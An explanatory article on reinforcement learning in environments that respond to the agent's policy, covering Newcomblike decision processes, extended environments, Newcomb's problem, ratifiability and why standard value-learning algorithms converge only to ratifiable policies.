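# Reinforcement learning in environments that simulate the agent

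## What is an environment that simulates the agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to make decisions. Whatever the agent interacts with is the environment. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward (a number, the higher the better), and the agent uses both to choose its next action. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

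A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on the history. A randomised policy gives each action a probability. Often the latest observation contains all the information relevant to the future. Researchers then call that observation the state, let the policy depend only on the state, and model the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and rules that determine the reward and the probability of each next state from the current state and action.

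The agent's goal is a high total reward, and rewards that come sooner usually count for more. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now. With $\gamma = 0$ the agent considers only the immediate reward, and with $\gamma = 1$ it gives all future rewards equal weight (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

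In the standard theory, the environment is a fixed function of the history. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, a man playing a video game. The game takes button presses as input and outputs pixels. Two players who press the same buttons see the same pixels, even if they would have responded differently from each other to some other screen.

Many real environments are not like that. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose its makers compare careful and aggressive driving by choosing a style at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving may well do better in the test. The makers then sell thousands of cars that always drive carefully, and other drivers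 find out and start to cut in on them. The careful manoeuvres are the same as in the test, but other drivers are now responding to the policy behind them. Recommendation systems have the same feature on a small scale. A viewer may skip a cat video because he knows that watching it would fill his page with more of them.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls such environments policy-dependent. Related work on performative reinforcement learning studies the same structure, in which deploying a policy $\pi$ turns the environment into an MDP whose transitions and rewards depend on $\pi$. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the idea to a 2023 paper by Mandal and colleagues and notes that most work on reinforcement learning ignores this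 dependence.

### Two definitions

Human drivers learn about a policy slowly, from experience and hearsay. A computer program that has the agent's code can learn about the policy directly, by running the code and checking the output. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on this possibility.

Write $x$ for what the agent receives in one turn, observation and reward together, and $y$ for an action. An agent is a function $\pi$ that maps a history ending in some $x_n$ to an action $y_n$. An ordinary environment is a function $\mu$ with

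$$x_{n+1} = \mu(x_1 y_1 \ldots x_n y_n).$$

An extended environment takes one more input:

$$x_{n+1} = \mu(\pi,\; x_1 y_1 \ldots x_n y_n).$$

The new input is the whole function $\pi$, not just the actions it has produced so far, so $\mu$ can evaluate $\pi$ on a history that has not occurred and make the reward depend on the result. What the agent would do on such a history is its hypothetical behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant give the everyday example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is a superb judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code. Whether the applicant gets the job depends on what he would do if he were alone with the goods, and an applicant who is rejected will never be alone with them.

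The agent still receives observations and rewards and returns actions, so any standard learning program can run unchanged in an extended environment. Alexander and colleagues compare extended environments to game-playing programs that simulate their environment to choose a move, except that here the environment simulates the agent. They keep the formal definition deterministic for simplicity. This makes the history a strictly redundant input, because $\mu$, $\pi$ and the number of turns determine it. They include it to keep the definition visibly similar to the ordinary one.

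Bell and colleagues had proposed a narrower definition a year earlier. A Newcomblike decision process (NDP) has states, actions and a discount factor, as an MDP does, but its transitions $T(s, a, \pi)$ and rewards $R(s, a, s', \pi)$ depend on the policy as well as on the current state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. The policy is a table of the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. $T$ and $R$ are defined even for actions that the policy never takes, so we can ask what an agent would earn if its policy were always to turn left but it turned right just this once.

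The only hypothetical behavior an NDP can respond to is what the agent would do in other states. Alexander and colleagues describe this limit in terms of histories. In an NDP, the alternative scenario may differ from the real history only in its most recent observation, while in an extended environment it may differ anywhere. Their software uses a version of extended environments that also allows randomness and includes NDPs as a special case.

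### Newcomb's problem

NDPs take their name from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the puzzle, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that you would take both. You know all this and must decide whether to take one box or both.

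Nozick retold the story in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), where the predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who is checking a theory of human psychology and first measures the state of your brain. He gave an argument for each choice. The first is that people who take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") almost certainly leave with a million dollars, while people who take both ("two-boxing") almost certainly leave with 1,000, so you should one-box. The second is that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way you get 1,000 dollars more by taking both. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in, 89 favored one-boxing and 37 favored two-boxing. Nozick pointed out that the two-boxers expected to leave with 1,000 dollars and still thought two-boxing was right. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*,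 reports that decades of debate have produced no consensus about which theory of choice is right for such problems.

As an NDP the problem has a single state and two actions. In dollars, the rewards are

$$R(\text{one-box}, \pi) = \begin{cases} 1{,}000{,}000 & \text{with probability } \pi(\text{one-box}) \\ 0 & \text{with probability } \pi(\text{two-box}) \end{cases}$$

$$R(\text{two-box}, \pi) = \begin{cases} 1{,}001{,}000 & \text{with probability } \pi(\text{one-box}) \\ 1{,}000 & \text{with probability } \pi(\text{two-box}) \end{cases}$$

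Bell and colleagues use smaller sums, 10 instead of the million and 5 instead of the thousand, but the structure is the same. The probability that the opaque box is full equals the policy's probability of one-boxing, and two-boxing adds the contents of the transparent box.

### What the predictor has access to

Whether the problem is unusual at all depends on what the alien's brain measurements detect, which the story does not specify.

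Suppose the predictor forecasts the action you will in fact take, and is right 90 per cent of the time whatever you do. You then find the million 90 per cent of the time if you one-box and 10 per cent of the time if you two-box. Given the action, the reward depends only on chance and not on your policy, so the problem is an ordinary MDP, in effect a two-armed bandit. Bell and colleagues make this point about most versions of the problem in the literature, which also assume that you cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee.

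The predictor used by Bell and colleagues reads the policy's action probabilities but cannot predict which action will be sampled. If an agent one-boxes at random half the time, the opaque box is full in half the rounds where it one-boxes and half the rounds where it two-boxes. With the predictor that forecasts actions with 90 per cent accuracy, the box is also full half the time overall, but nearly all the full boxes come in rounds where the agent one-boxes. When the predictor reads only the policy, and the policy stays fixed, the action in a given round therefore carries no information about the box in that round. Bell and colleagues think a predictor that reads only the policy is the more realistic model for AI systems, which can act pseudo-randomly even when someone who knows their source code can predict the distribution.

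A predictor of this sort can also be unreliable. Aryal and colleagues use one with an accuracy $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1, which reads the probability $p$ of one-boxing and then predicts one-boxing with probability

$$p\,(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha).$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this equals $p$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it is one half whatever the policy. At $\alpha = 0.9$ an agent that always one-boxes finds the million nine times in ten. Either sort of predictor can therefore be right 90 per cent of the time, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the problem is an MDP.

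Bell and colleagues note that the environment can always estimate the agent's action probabilities by sampling. It therefore doesn't need to analyze the agent's source code, which may be infeasible. For Newcomb's problem, a single sample is enough. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent once, with fresh random numbers, and fills the box when the copy one-boxes, then the box is full with probability $\pi(\text{one-box})$, as the NDP requires.

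Nozick had a harsher rule, under which the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects you to base your choice on some random event. This rule also responds to the policy, but discontinuously: an agent that is certain to one-box gets the million, while an agent that one-boxes at random 999 times in 1,000 gets nothing on those 999 occasions. Bell and colleagues work mainly with continuous NDPs, where a small change in the policy's probabilities makes only a small change in transitions and rewards. Estimating the policy by sampling always gives a continuous NDP.

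The outcome also depends on when the environment reads the agent's policy. An agent could toss a coin beforehand to choose between two deterministic policies. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the environment responds to the policy chosen by the toss, and the odds of the toss have no effect. For example, in a game where the agent picks heads or tails and the predictor wins by naming the same side, the agent wins half the time if it tosses its coin after the predictor reads its policy, but always loses if it tosses before.

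An extended environment has wider access than any of these predictors because it can run the policy on any history, such as the real history with every reward set to zero or the real history in reverse order. Some of these histories are impossible, meaning that they contain an action the agent would not have taken. For example, suppose the agent went left, got a reward, and went left again, but would have gone right the second time if the reward had been zero. Changing that reward to zero in the record creates an impossible history, because the record still shows the agent going left the second time. The policy is a function, so it still returns an action for this history, and the environment can make the next reward depend on that action.

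### How to build one

An ordinary environment can't get the same information by letting the agent go down one path, recording what it does, restoring the environment's earlier state, and sending the agent down another path. As Alexander and colleagues explain, the agent remembers the first path. In Newcomb's problem, the host would offer the boxes, note the choice, fill the opaque box accordingly, and make the offer again. But the second choice is a response to a history with two offers in it, so an agent that one-boxed the first time might two-box now. The host needed to know what the agent does on a first offer before making one. Wiping the agent's memory between offers would solve this, but it takes control over the inside of the agent, which an ordinary environment doesn't have, and anyone with that much control could run a copy of the agent instead.

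The software library that Alexander and colleagues published does use copies. When an extended environment starts up, it receives the agent's class, meaning the code from which a program can create any number of fresh, untrained agents. One environment in the library, IgnoreRewards, pays the agent for acting as it would have acted if every reward so far had been zero. It works like this:

1. At the start, the environment creates one copy of the agent from the class and stores it.
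2. On each turn the real agent acts. The environment gives the copy the current observation and records the copy's action.
3. If the two actions match, the reward is +1. If they differ, it is −1.
4. The real agent learns from the turn in the normal way, with its true reward. The environment trains the copy on the same turn, but with the reward set to zero.

The last step keeps the copy in the state the real agent would be in after an identical history without rewards. For the same reason, the copy learns from the real agent's action, even on turns when the copy chose differently.

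This takes little compute, because the environment maintains one copy of the agent and trains it once per turn. Other extended environments are easy to define but impractical to run. One in the same paper rewards the agent for acting as it would if the history were reversed. Each new turn goes at the start of the reversed history, and a learning program's behavior may depend on the order of its training data, so the environment has to create a new copy every turn and train it from scratch. Over 100,000 turns, that takes about five billion training steps, compared with 100,000 for IgnoreRewards.

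This works only if the copy takes the action that the real agent would have taken. Many agents don't meet this condition. An agent that explores by drawing its own random numbers may go left while an identically trained copy goes right, and IgnoreRewards would then punish a difference that has nothing to do with rewards. An agent that keeps notes in a file on disk causes a worse problem, because the copy writes to the same file and so alters the behaviour of the agent it is meant to predict. Alexander and colleagues therefore require the class to be semi-deterministic, meaning that within one run of the whole program, any two instances with identical training must act identically. Agents can still use randomness if all instances read their random numbers from a common list that the program generated in advance and that none of them can change.

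In Newcomb's problem, suppose the environment trains its copy exactly as the real agent trains, offers it the boxes, and fills the opaque box if the copy one-boxes. If the copy draws fresh random numbers, the environment is the NDP given above. If the copy reads from the common list instead, it chooses the same action that the real agent is about to take, even if the agent chooses at random. The environment then predicts the agent's actions perfectly, so the agent faces an ordinary decision problem in which one-boxing pays a million dollars and two-boxing pays a thousand.

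## Which policy is best there, and which standard results fail?

In a Newcomblike decision process, the policy selects the actions, and the environment also responds to it directly. Bell and colleagues count both effects when they define the best policy. For a given distribution over starting states, a policy $\pi$ is optimal if it maximises

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \pi)\right].$$

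The policy $\pi$ generates the actions $a_t$ and is also the last argument of $R$. To compare two policies, we therefore have to let the environment respond to each of them, rather than hold its response to the first fixed while we try the second.

Take Newcomb's problem with the payoffs of Bell and colleagues, where the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy one-boxes, which is also the probability that the opaque box is full. The action value $q(a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ while the policy, and so the prediction, stays fixed:

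$$q(\text{one-box}) = 10p, \qquad q(\text{two-box}) = 5 + 10p.$$

The value of the policy is the average of the two, weighted by how often the policy takes each action:

$$V(p) = p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.$$

We can get the same result more quickly by considering each box separately. The agent always takes the opaque box, which yields $10p$ on average, and it takes the transparent box with probability $1-p$, which yields $5(1-p)$ on average.

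| Probability of one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing in every row, but the best policy is to always one-box. This is because the action values in a row compare the two actions under the same prediction, while moving from one row to the next also changes the prediction. If $p$ goes up by 0.1, the agent leaves the transparent box behind more often, so it loses 0.5 on average, but the opaque box is also full more often, so it gains 1 on average.

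How accurate the predictor must be for one-boxing to be best depends on the payoffs. With Aryal and colleagues' unreliable predictor, which has accuracy $\alpha$, the probability of a full box rises by $2\alpha - 1$ per unit of $p$. The policy's value therefore changes by $10(2\alpha - 1) - 5$ per unit of $p$, which is positive only if $\alpha$ is above 0.75. Below that, always two-boxing is best, and at exactly 0.75 every policy earns 7.5. Aryal and colleagues put 1 in the transparent box instead of 5, which lowers the threshold to 0.55. With Nozick's payoffs of a million and a thousand, it is 0.5005.

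Continuous NDPs always have an optimal policy. The value changes continuously with the policy's probabilities, the set of possible policies is closed and bounded, and a continuous function on such a set reaches a maximum. Several other familiar facts about MDPs do not hold for continuous NDPs.

### Results that fail

**Every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy.** With a single state, this holds because a policy's value is an average of fixed action values, and an average can't exceed the largest of them.

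Bell and colleagues give a counterexample from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, called Death in Damascus. Death will come for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you die if you are in the same city as Death. He has already decided where to go, and he chose the city where he predicts you will be. As an NDP, survival is worth 10 and death 0, and Death goes to each city with the probability that your policy goes there. If $p$ is the probability of staying in Damascus, then staying is worth $10(1-p)$ and fleeing is worth $10p$, so

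$$V(p) = 20p(1-p).$$

Both deterministic policies earn 0. The best policy tosses a fair coin and earns 5, because Death reads the policy but can't foresee the toss.

The best mixture may favor one city. In an asymmetric version, an agent that meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5. If $a$ is the probability of going to Aleppo, the value is $20a - 15a^2$, which reaches its maximum of about 6.7 at $a = 2/3$.

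**An optimal policy randomises only between equally good actions.** In an MDP, if one action were worse than another, the policy could gain by dropping it. At the optimum in Death in Damascus, the two actions are indeed equally good. Bell and colleagues show that this is not so in general, with two actions whose rewards are

$$R(a_1, \pi) = 1 - 100\left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2, \qquad R(a_2, \pi) = -100\left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2,$$

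where $p$ is the probability of $a_1$. The environment penalises any departure from an even mixture, and $a_1$ is always worth exactly 1 more than $a_2$. The best policy has $p = 0.505$. It takes the worse action 49.5 per cent of the time and earns about 0.50. An agent that always took the better action would earn −24.

**Bellman's optimality equation.** Standard methods for solving an MDP rest on an equation due to Richard Bellman. Under an optimal policy, the value of a state equals the value of the best action there, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards:

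$$v(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\, v(s')\right].$$

Newcomb's problem ends after one choice, so Bellman's equation reduces to $V = \max_a q(a)$. For the optimal policy, the left side is 10 and the right side is 15. For a policy that one-boxes with probability $p$, the equation becomes $5 + 5p = 5 + 10p$, which holds only at $p = 0$. The only policy that satisfies Bellman's equation is therefore always two-boxing, which is the worst policy.

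Policy improvement fails for the same reason. In an MDP, an agent that switches to actions with higher action values never ends up with a worse policy. Here, if an agent always one-boxes, its action values are 15 for two-boxing and 10 for one-boxing, so it switches to two-boxing and its earnings fall from 10 to 5.

**An MDP always has one policy that is best from every starting state.** Bell and colleagues note that in an NDP the optimal policy can depend on where the agent starts. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives an example. Omega, a being that never lies and predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for 100 dollars. On heads, it gives you 10,000 dollars, but only if you would have paid the 100 on tails.

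We can treat heads and tails as two starting states. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy pays on tails, and suppose Omega hands over the 10,000 with that same probability on heads. Before the toss, the expected gain in dollars is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 10{,}000\,p - \tfrac12 \cdot 100\,p = 4{,}950\,p,$$

so the best policy always pays. If the process starts on tails, the expected gain is $-100p$, and the best policy never pays. No single policy is best in both cases, because the reward on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

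**An optimal policy may not exist.** A finite MDP with discounting always has one, but an NDP may not if its response to the policy is discontinuous, as Bell and colleagues point out. Suppose the host in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box unless the agent is certain to two-box. An agent that one-boxes with probability $p > 0$ then earns $15 - 5p$ on average. This is 14.95 at $p = 0.01$ and 14.995 at $p = 0.001$, but an agent with $p = 0$ earns only 5. No policy is best, because any policy with $p > 0$ can be improved by choosing a smaller positive $p$.

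A host that estimates the policy by sampling can't follow a discontinuous rule, because its response always varies continuously with the policy. A discontinuous rule can still have an optimal policy. For example, Nozick's rule leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomises at all, and always one-boxing is still the best policy, earning 10.

**In an extended environment, behaviour that never occurs can affect the reward.** Alexander and colleagues prove that two agents can earn different rewards there even if they act alike on every history that can arise for them. In an ordinary environment, such agents, which they call traditionally equivalent, earn the same reward.

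The proof uses an environment with two actions, $a$ and $b$. At the start, the environment simulates the agent on a made-up history in which it has just taken $b$ on its first turn. If the simulated agent takes $a$ next, the real agent receives a reward of 1. Otherwise it receives 0. Every later reward is 0. Suppose one agent always takes $a$, and another takes $a$ on every history except the made-up one, where it takes $b$. Neither agent ever takes $b$ on its first turn, so the made-up history is impossible for both, and they always take the same actions in actual play. But the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.

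An optimal policy for an extended environment may therefore have to specify what the agent does after an action it would never take. We can't leave the policy undefined for situations the agent never reaches, as we can in an MDP, and a programmer can't tell from two agents' recorded behaviour which will score better.

### A free reward that the best policy refuses

Newcomb's problem ends after one choice. Alexander and colleagues built an environment, Tempting Button, that creates a similar conflict over many turns. On each turn, a button is in front of the agent with probability 25 per cent.

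- If there is a button, the agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it.
- If there is no button, the agent's action has no effect. The environment simulates what the agent would have done on this turn if there had been a button. The agent gets −1 if it would have pushed and +1 if it would not.

Suppose the agent pushes with probability $p$ whenever it sees a button. A turn with a button is then worth $2p - 1$ on average, and a turn without one is worth $1 - 2p$. The average over all turns is

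$$0.25(2p - 1) + 0.75(1 - 2p) = 0.5 - p.$$

An agent that always pushes loses half a point per turn, while one that never pushes gains half a point. Yet when a button appears, pushing it is worth 2 points more than leaving it. That push has no bad consequences, because the simulations on other turns depend on what the agent would do on those turns, not on whether it pushed this time.

An agent would have difficulty discovering this from its rewards. It sees that pushing the button brings a reward, but on turns without a button, the rewards it sees don't depend on the action it just took. To connect those rewards to pushing, it would have to consider what it would have done if there had been a button.

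In 2022 Alexander and colleagues published scores for four standard learning algorithms, each run for 100,000 turns with each of five random seeds. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values, and DQN estimates them with a neural network. A2C and PPO adjust the policy's probabilities directly, using estimated values as a guide.

| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Implied rate of pushing |
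|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | almost 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

The last column follows from the formula $0.5 - p$. An agent that pushed half the time would score 0, so all four algorithms did worse than choosing at random. PPO's better score doesn't show that it learned the rule, because an algorithm that was just slower to learn that pushing buttons gives reward would also push less often and lose less.

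### Choosing a policy in advance

Before Omega tosses its coin, a policy of paying is clearly better. But Nesov asks whether you should pay once you know that the coin came up tails and that you will never see the 10,000 dollars. Nesov specifies that you hear of the game only after the toss, so you could not have made yourself pay by signing a contract that fined you 1,000 dollars for refusing. Nesov also specifies that you will never meet Omega again.

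Commenters on the post disagreed. One argued that if you want to be someone who pays when asked, you have to pay when asked. Another replied that the coin has already been tossed, and handing over 100 dollars now doesn't increase your chance of getting anything.

An agent that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem collects the 10 itself, but an agent that pays in Nesov's puzzle gets nothing for it. The gain goes to the same agent in the case where the coin came up heads. The *Counterfactual Mugging* entry in the LessWrong wiki calls cases like the first "all-upside" and cases like the second "mixed-upside". Someone can accept planning in advance in all-upside cases and still reject it in mixed-upside ones.

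Another reader invented a rival to Omega called No-mega, who gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you might meet either of them, the best policy depends on how likely each meeting is. Suppose you meet No-mega with probability $r$ and otherwise meet Omega, who tosses the coin. A policy of paying earns $4{,}950(1-r)$ dollars on average and a policy of refusing earns $10{,}000\,r$, so paying is better only if $r$ is below about one third. An agent that plans in advance therefore needs probabilities for the situations it might face, just as finding the optimal policy of an NDP requires a distribution over starting states.

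*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes an algorithm that pays Omega. The approach later became known as updateless decision theory. The agent is a program $S$ whose input contains all its memories and sensory data. It models the world as a larger program that calls $S$. For each output it could return, $S$ estimates how the larger program would then run, and returns the output with the highest expected utility.

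For Nesov's puzzle, the larger program has two branches, each with probability one half. In the first, Omega asks $S$ for 100 dollars. In the second, Omega predicts what $S$ would do in the first, and pays 10,000 dollars if it predicts that $S$ would pay. An agent that updates its beliefs in the usual way would give the second branch a probability of zero on learning that it is in the first. Dai's algorithm doesn't make this update, so both branches keep their weight of one half. The agent therefore compares an expected cost of 50 dollars with an expected gain of 5,000 dollars, and pays.

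The difficult part is estimating how the agent's output affects Omega's prediction. Dai assigns this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and leaves open how it would work. An NDP needs no such estimate, because its definition specifies the rewards and transitions for every policy.

The 2009 algorithm selects an output only for the input it has received, rather than a whole policy. In 2010, Dai found a case in which this matters. Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets 10 dollars if they choose differently, and nothing otherwise. Copy 1 can't solve this by considering what its choice implies about copy 2. If choosing a letter implies that copy 2 chooses the same one, both get nothing whichever letter copy 1 chooses. If it implies that copy 2 chooses the other letter, A and B look equally good, and two copies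 that break the tie in the same way choose the same letter and get nothing. Dai's revised algorithm first selects the best complete table of inputs and outputs, for example A for copy 1 and B for copy 2. Each copy then looks up its own number. This is optimisation over whole policies, as in Bell and colleagues' definition.

### Must a rational choice be ratifiable?

Many philosophers don't accept that the best policy determines what it is rational to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes causal decision theory (CDT), on which rationality concerns acts and an agent should evaluate an act by what it would bring about in the agent's actual circumstances. On this view, Nozick's argument for two-boxing holds even if the predictor is certain to be right.

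The usual objection is Nozick's other argument, that one-boxers end up richer. *On Functional Decision Theory* sets out this argument for a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. Suppose the second box always holds 5, and the predictor puts 10 in the first if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent with that policy finds the 10 and leaves the 5. An agent whose policy is to take both boxes finds the first one empty and gets 5. The first agent gets more, but when it chose, it could see that taking both boxes would have given it 15.

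Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they can agree that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, while maintaining that one-boxing is irrational.

Ratifiability, which Richard Jeffrey introduced in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, is one way to make the demand on acts precise. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes it as an equilibrium concept for an individual's decisions. A decision is ratifiable if the act it selects still looks best on the probabilities you would have once you had settled on that decision. Bell and colleagues apply the idea to NDPs by treating the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act. A policy is then ratifiable if it uses only actions that have the highest action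 value when the agent follows that policy.

In Newcomb's problem, the only policy that meets this condition is to always two-box, because two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing whatever the policy. The condition therefore rules out the best policy. In Death in Damascus, the only policy that meets it is to choose between the cities with a fair coin, which is also optimal, because leaning towards one city makes the other safer.

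Sometimes several policies are ratifiable. Bell and colleagues describe a game in which you and an opponent each choose $a$ or $b$, and the opponent samples its choice from your policy. You get 2 if you both choose $a$, 1 if you both choose $b$, and nothing if your choices differ. Always choosing $a$ is ratifiable and earns 2. Always choosing $b$ is also ratifiable, because $b$ is the best response to an opponent that plays $b$, but it earns only 1. A third ratifiable policy chooses $a$ with probability 1/3 and earns 2/3 on average.

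The Stanford Encyclopedia treats as open the question of what an agent should do when several options are ratifiable, or none are. An agent that can't randomise has no ratifiable option in Death in Damascus. Gallow (2020) and Barnett (2022) propose comparing options by their degree of ratifiability, which is how much better or worse an option is than its rival once you have settled on it. In the asymmetric version, if you settle on Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 5 and Damascus 10, a shortfall of 5. If you settle on Damascus, the shortfall is 10, so their rule favours Aleppo. In Newcomb's problem it favours two-boxing, which has an advantage of 5, over one-boxing, which has a shortfall of 5. Borchert and Spencer (2024) argue that solutions to problems like Death in Damascus are hard to reconcile with two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

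Someone who defends the optimal policy of an NDP can reply that the reward depends on the policy by stipulation, and the task is to get as much reward as possible. Alexander and colleagues remark that once the problem is stated as an NDP or an extended environment, the best strategy is clearly to one-box. They are right about which policy earns most, and a defender of CDT has no reason to disagree. A programmer who installs a one-boxing policy before the predictor reads it causes the opaque box to be full, so by CDT's own standard the programmer should install that policy.

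*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that Newcomb's problem separates causal from evidential decision theory (which recommends the act that would be the best news) only if the agent has ample time to think after the predictor has set up the boxes, because earlier thinking might causally influence the prediction. The formula for $V(\pi)$ does not cover an agent that deliberates again at that point, because it compares policies from the start, on the assumption that the agent will follow the one selected. If the agent instead reconsiders each action by its action value, it two-boxes. Its policy was then to two-box all along, so a predictor that read the policy has left the opaque box empty.

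The stipulation also leaves the starting distribution unspecified. With Omega's coin, the policy that is best before the toss is the worst after tails, and the definition of optimality applies equally well at both points. Someone has to decide from which point to evaluate the policy, and Nesov's readers disagreed about that choice.

Ratifiability matters to Bell and colleagues because ordinary value-learning algorithms can converge only to ratifiable policies. They take no side on whether rational agents must make ratifiable choices.

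## What do ordinary value-learning algorithms converge to?

A value-based learner keeps an estimate $Q(a \mid s)$ of the value of each action in each state and uses those estimates to choose its actions. Bell and colleagues study value-based learners because these methods are very well developed and because most real environments respond mainly to actions and only partly to the policy.

The best-known way to update the estimates is Q-learning. After the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it sets

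$$Q(a \mid s) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(a \mid s) + \eta\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a' \mid s')\right),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate moves. A variant called SARSA replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action that the learner actually takes next. Expected SARSA uses the average over the learner's policy. If a problem ends after one choice, nothing follows the reward and all three rules reduce to $Q(a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)Q(a) + \eta r$. With $\eta = 1/n$ on the $n$th try, $Q(a)$ is the plain average of the rewards that have followed $a$.

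The learner also needs a rule for choosing actions. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise tries a different one at random. A softmax learner takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the temperature. At a high temperature it chooses almost evenly, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Both learners usually reduce $\varepsilon$ or $\beta$ towards zero over time, so they explore a lot at first and become greedy later.

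Suppose a softmax learner plays many rounds of Newcomb's problem, with 10 or nothing in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one, and the predictor reads the learner's current policy before each round. Two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing under every policy. If the learner lowers its temperature $\beta$ slowly enough for its value estimates to stay accurate, its estimates for the two actions therefore differ by 5 at every temperature, and it one-boxes with probability $1/(1+e^{5/\beta})$.

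| Temperature | Probability of one-boxing | Estimate for one-boxing | Estimate for two-boxing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very high | 0.50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 7.50 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 6.34 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 5.38 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.03 |

The learner's reward falls as it learns, although every estimate in the table is correct. As it two-boxes more often, the opaque box is full less often, and this lowers the estimates for both actions by the same amount. The learner acts only on the difference between them, which doesn't change.

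### Why only ratifiable policies can be limits

The main theorem of Bell and colleagues generalises this example. It makes two assumptions about the learner:

- It becomes greedy. For any fixed margin, the probability that it takes an action whose estimate is below the best one by more than that margin goes to zero.
- Its estimates are accurate in the limit. If its policy converges to some $\pi_\infty$, then its estimates converge to the true action values under $\pi_\infty$.

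If such a learner's policy converges, the limit $\pi_\infty$ is ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. To see why, suppose $\pi_\infty$ is not ratifiable in one of these states. Then it takes some action $a$ there with probability $c > 0$, although another action $b$ is worth $d$ more.

1. The estimates are accurate in the limit, so eventually each is within $d/4$ of its true value. From then on, the estimate for $b$ is at least $d/2$ above the estimate for $a$.
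2. The policy converges, so eventually the learner always takes $a$ with probability at least $c/2$.
3. The learner therefore goes on taking, with probability at least $c/2$, an action whose estimate is at least $d/2$ below the best. This contradicts the assumption that it becomes greedy.

In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box. A learner that meets the two assumptions either settles on that policy or never settles on one, so it can't converge to the optimal policy.

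The theorem holds for any number of states, however the learner stores its estimates. The second assumption is harder to establish. Bell and colleagues prove it under all three update rules for tabular learners, which keep a separate entry for every state and action. Their proof requires that the environment is continuous, that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that its learning rates are suitable. For neural networks, they assume without proof that the estimates converge to the right values.

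Continuity matters because it ensures that as the policy approaches its limit, the rewards approach those of the limit policy. Nozick's rule is discontinuous because it leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomises at all, so a learner that keeps exploring never finds a full box. However close its policy comes to always one-boxing, it observes rewards of 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, while under the limit policy these actions are worth 10 and 15.

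Every continuous NDP has at least one ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues derive this from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to prove that games have equilibria. For each policy $\pi$, let $B(\pi)$ be the set of best responses to $\pi$, meaning the policies that use only the best actions under $\pi$. This set is never empty, and it contains every mixture of its members. Because the action values change continuously with $\pi$, if a sequence of policies converges and their best responses also converge, the limit of the best responses is a best response to the limit of the policies. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some $\pi$ belongs to its own $B(\pi)$, which means that $\pi$ is ratifiable.

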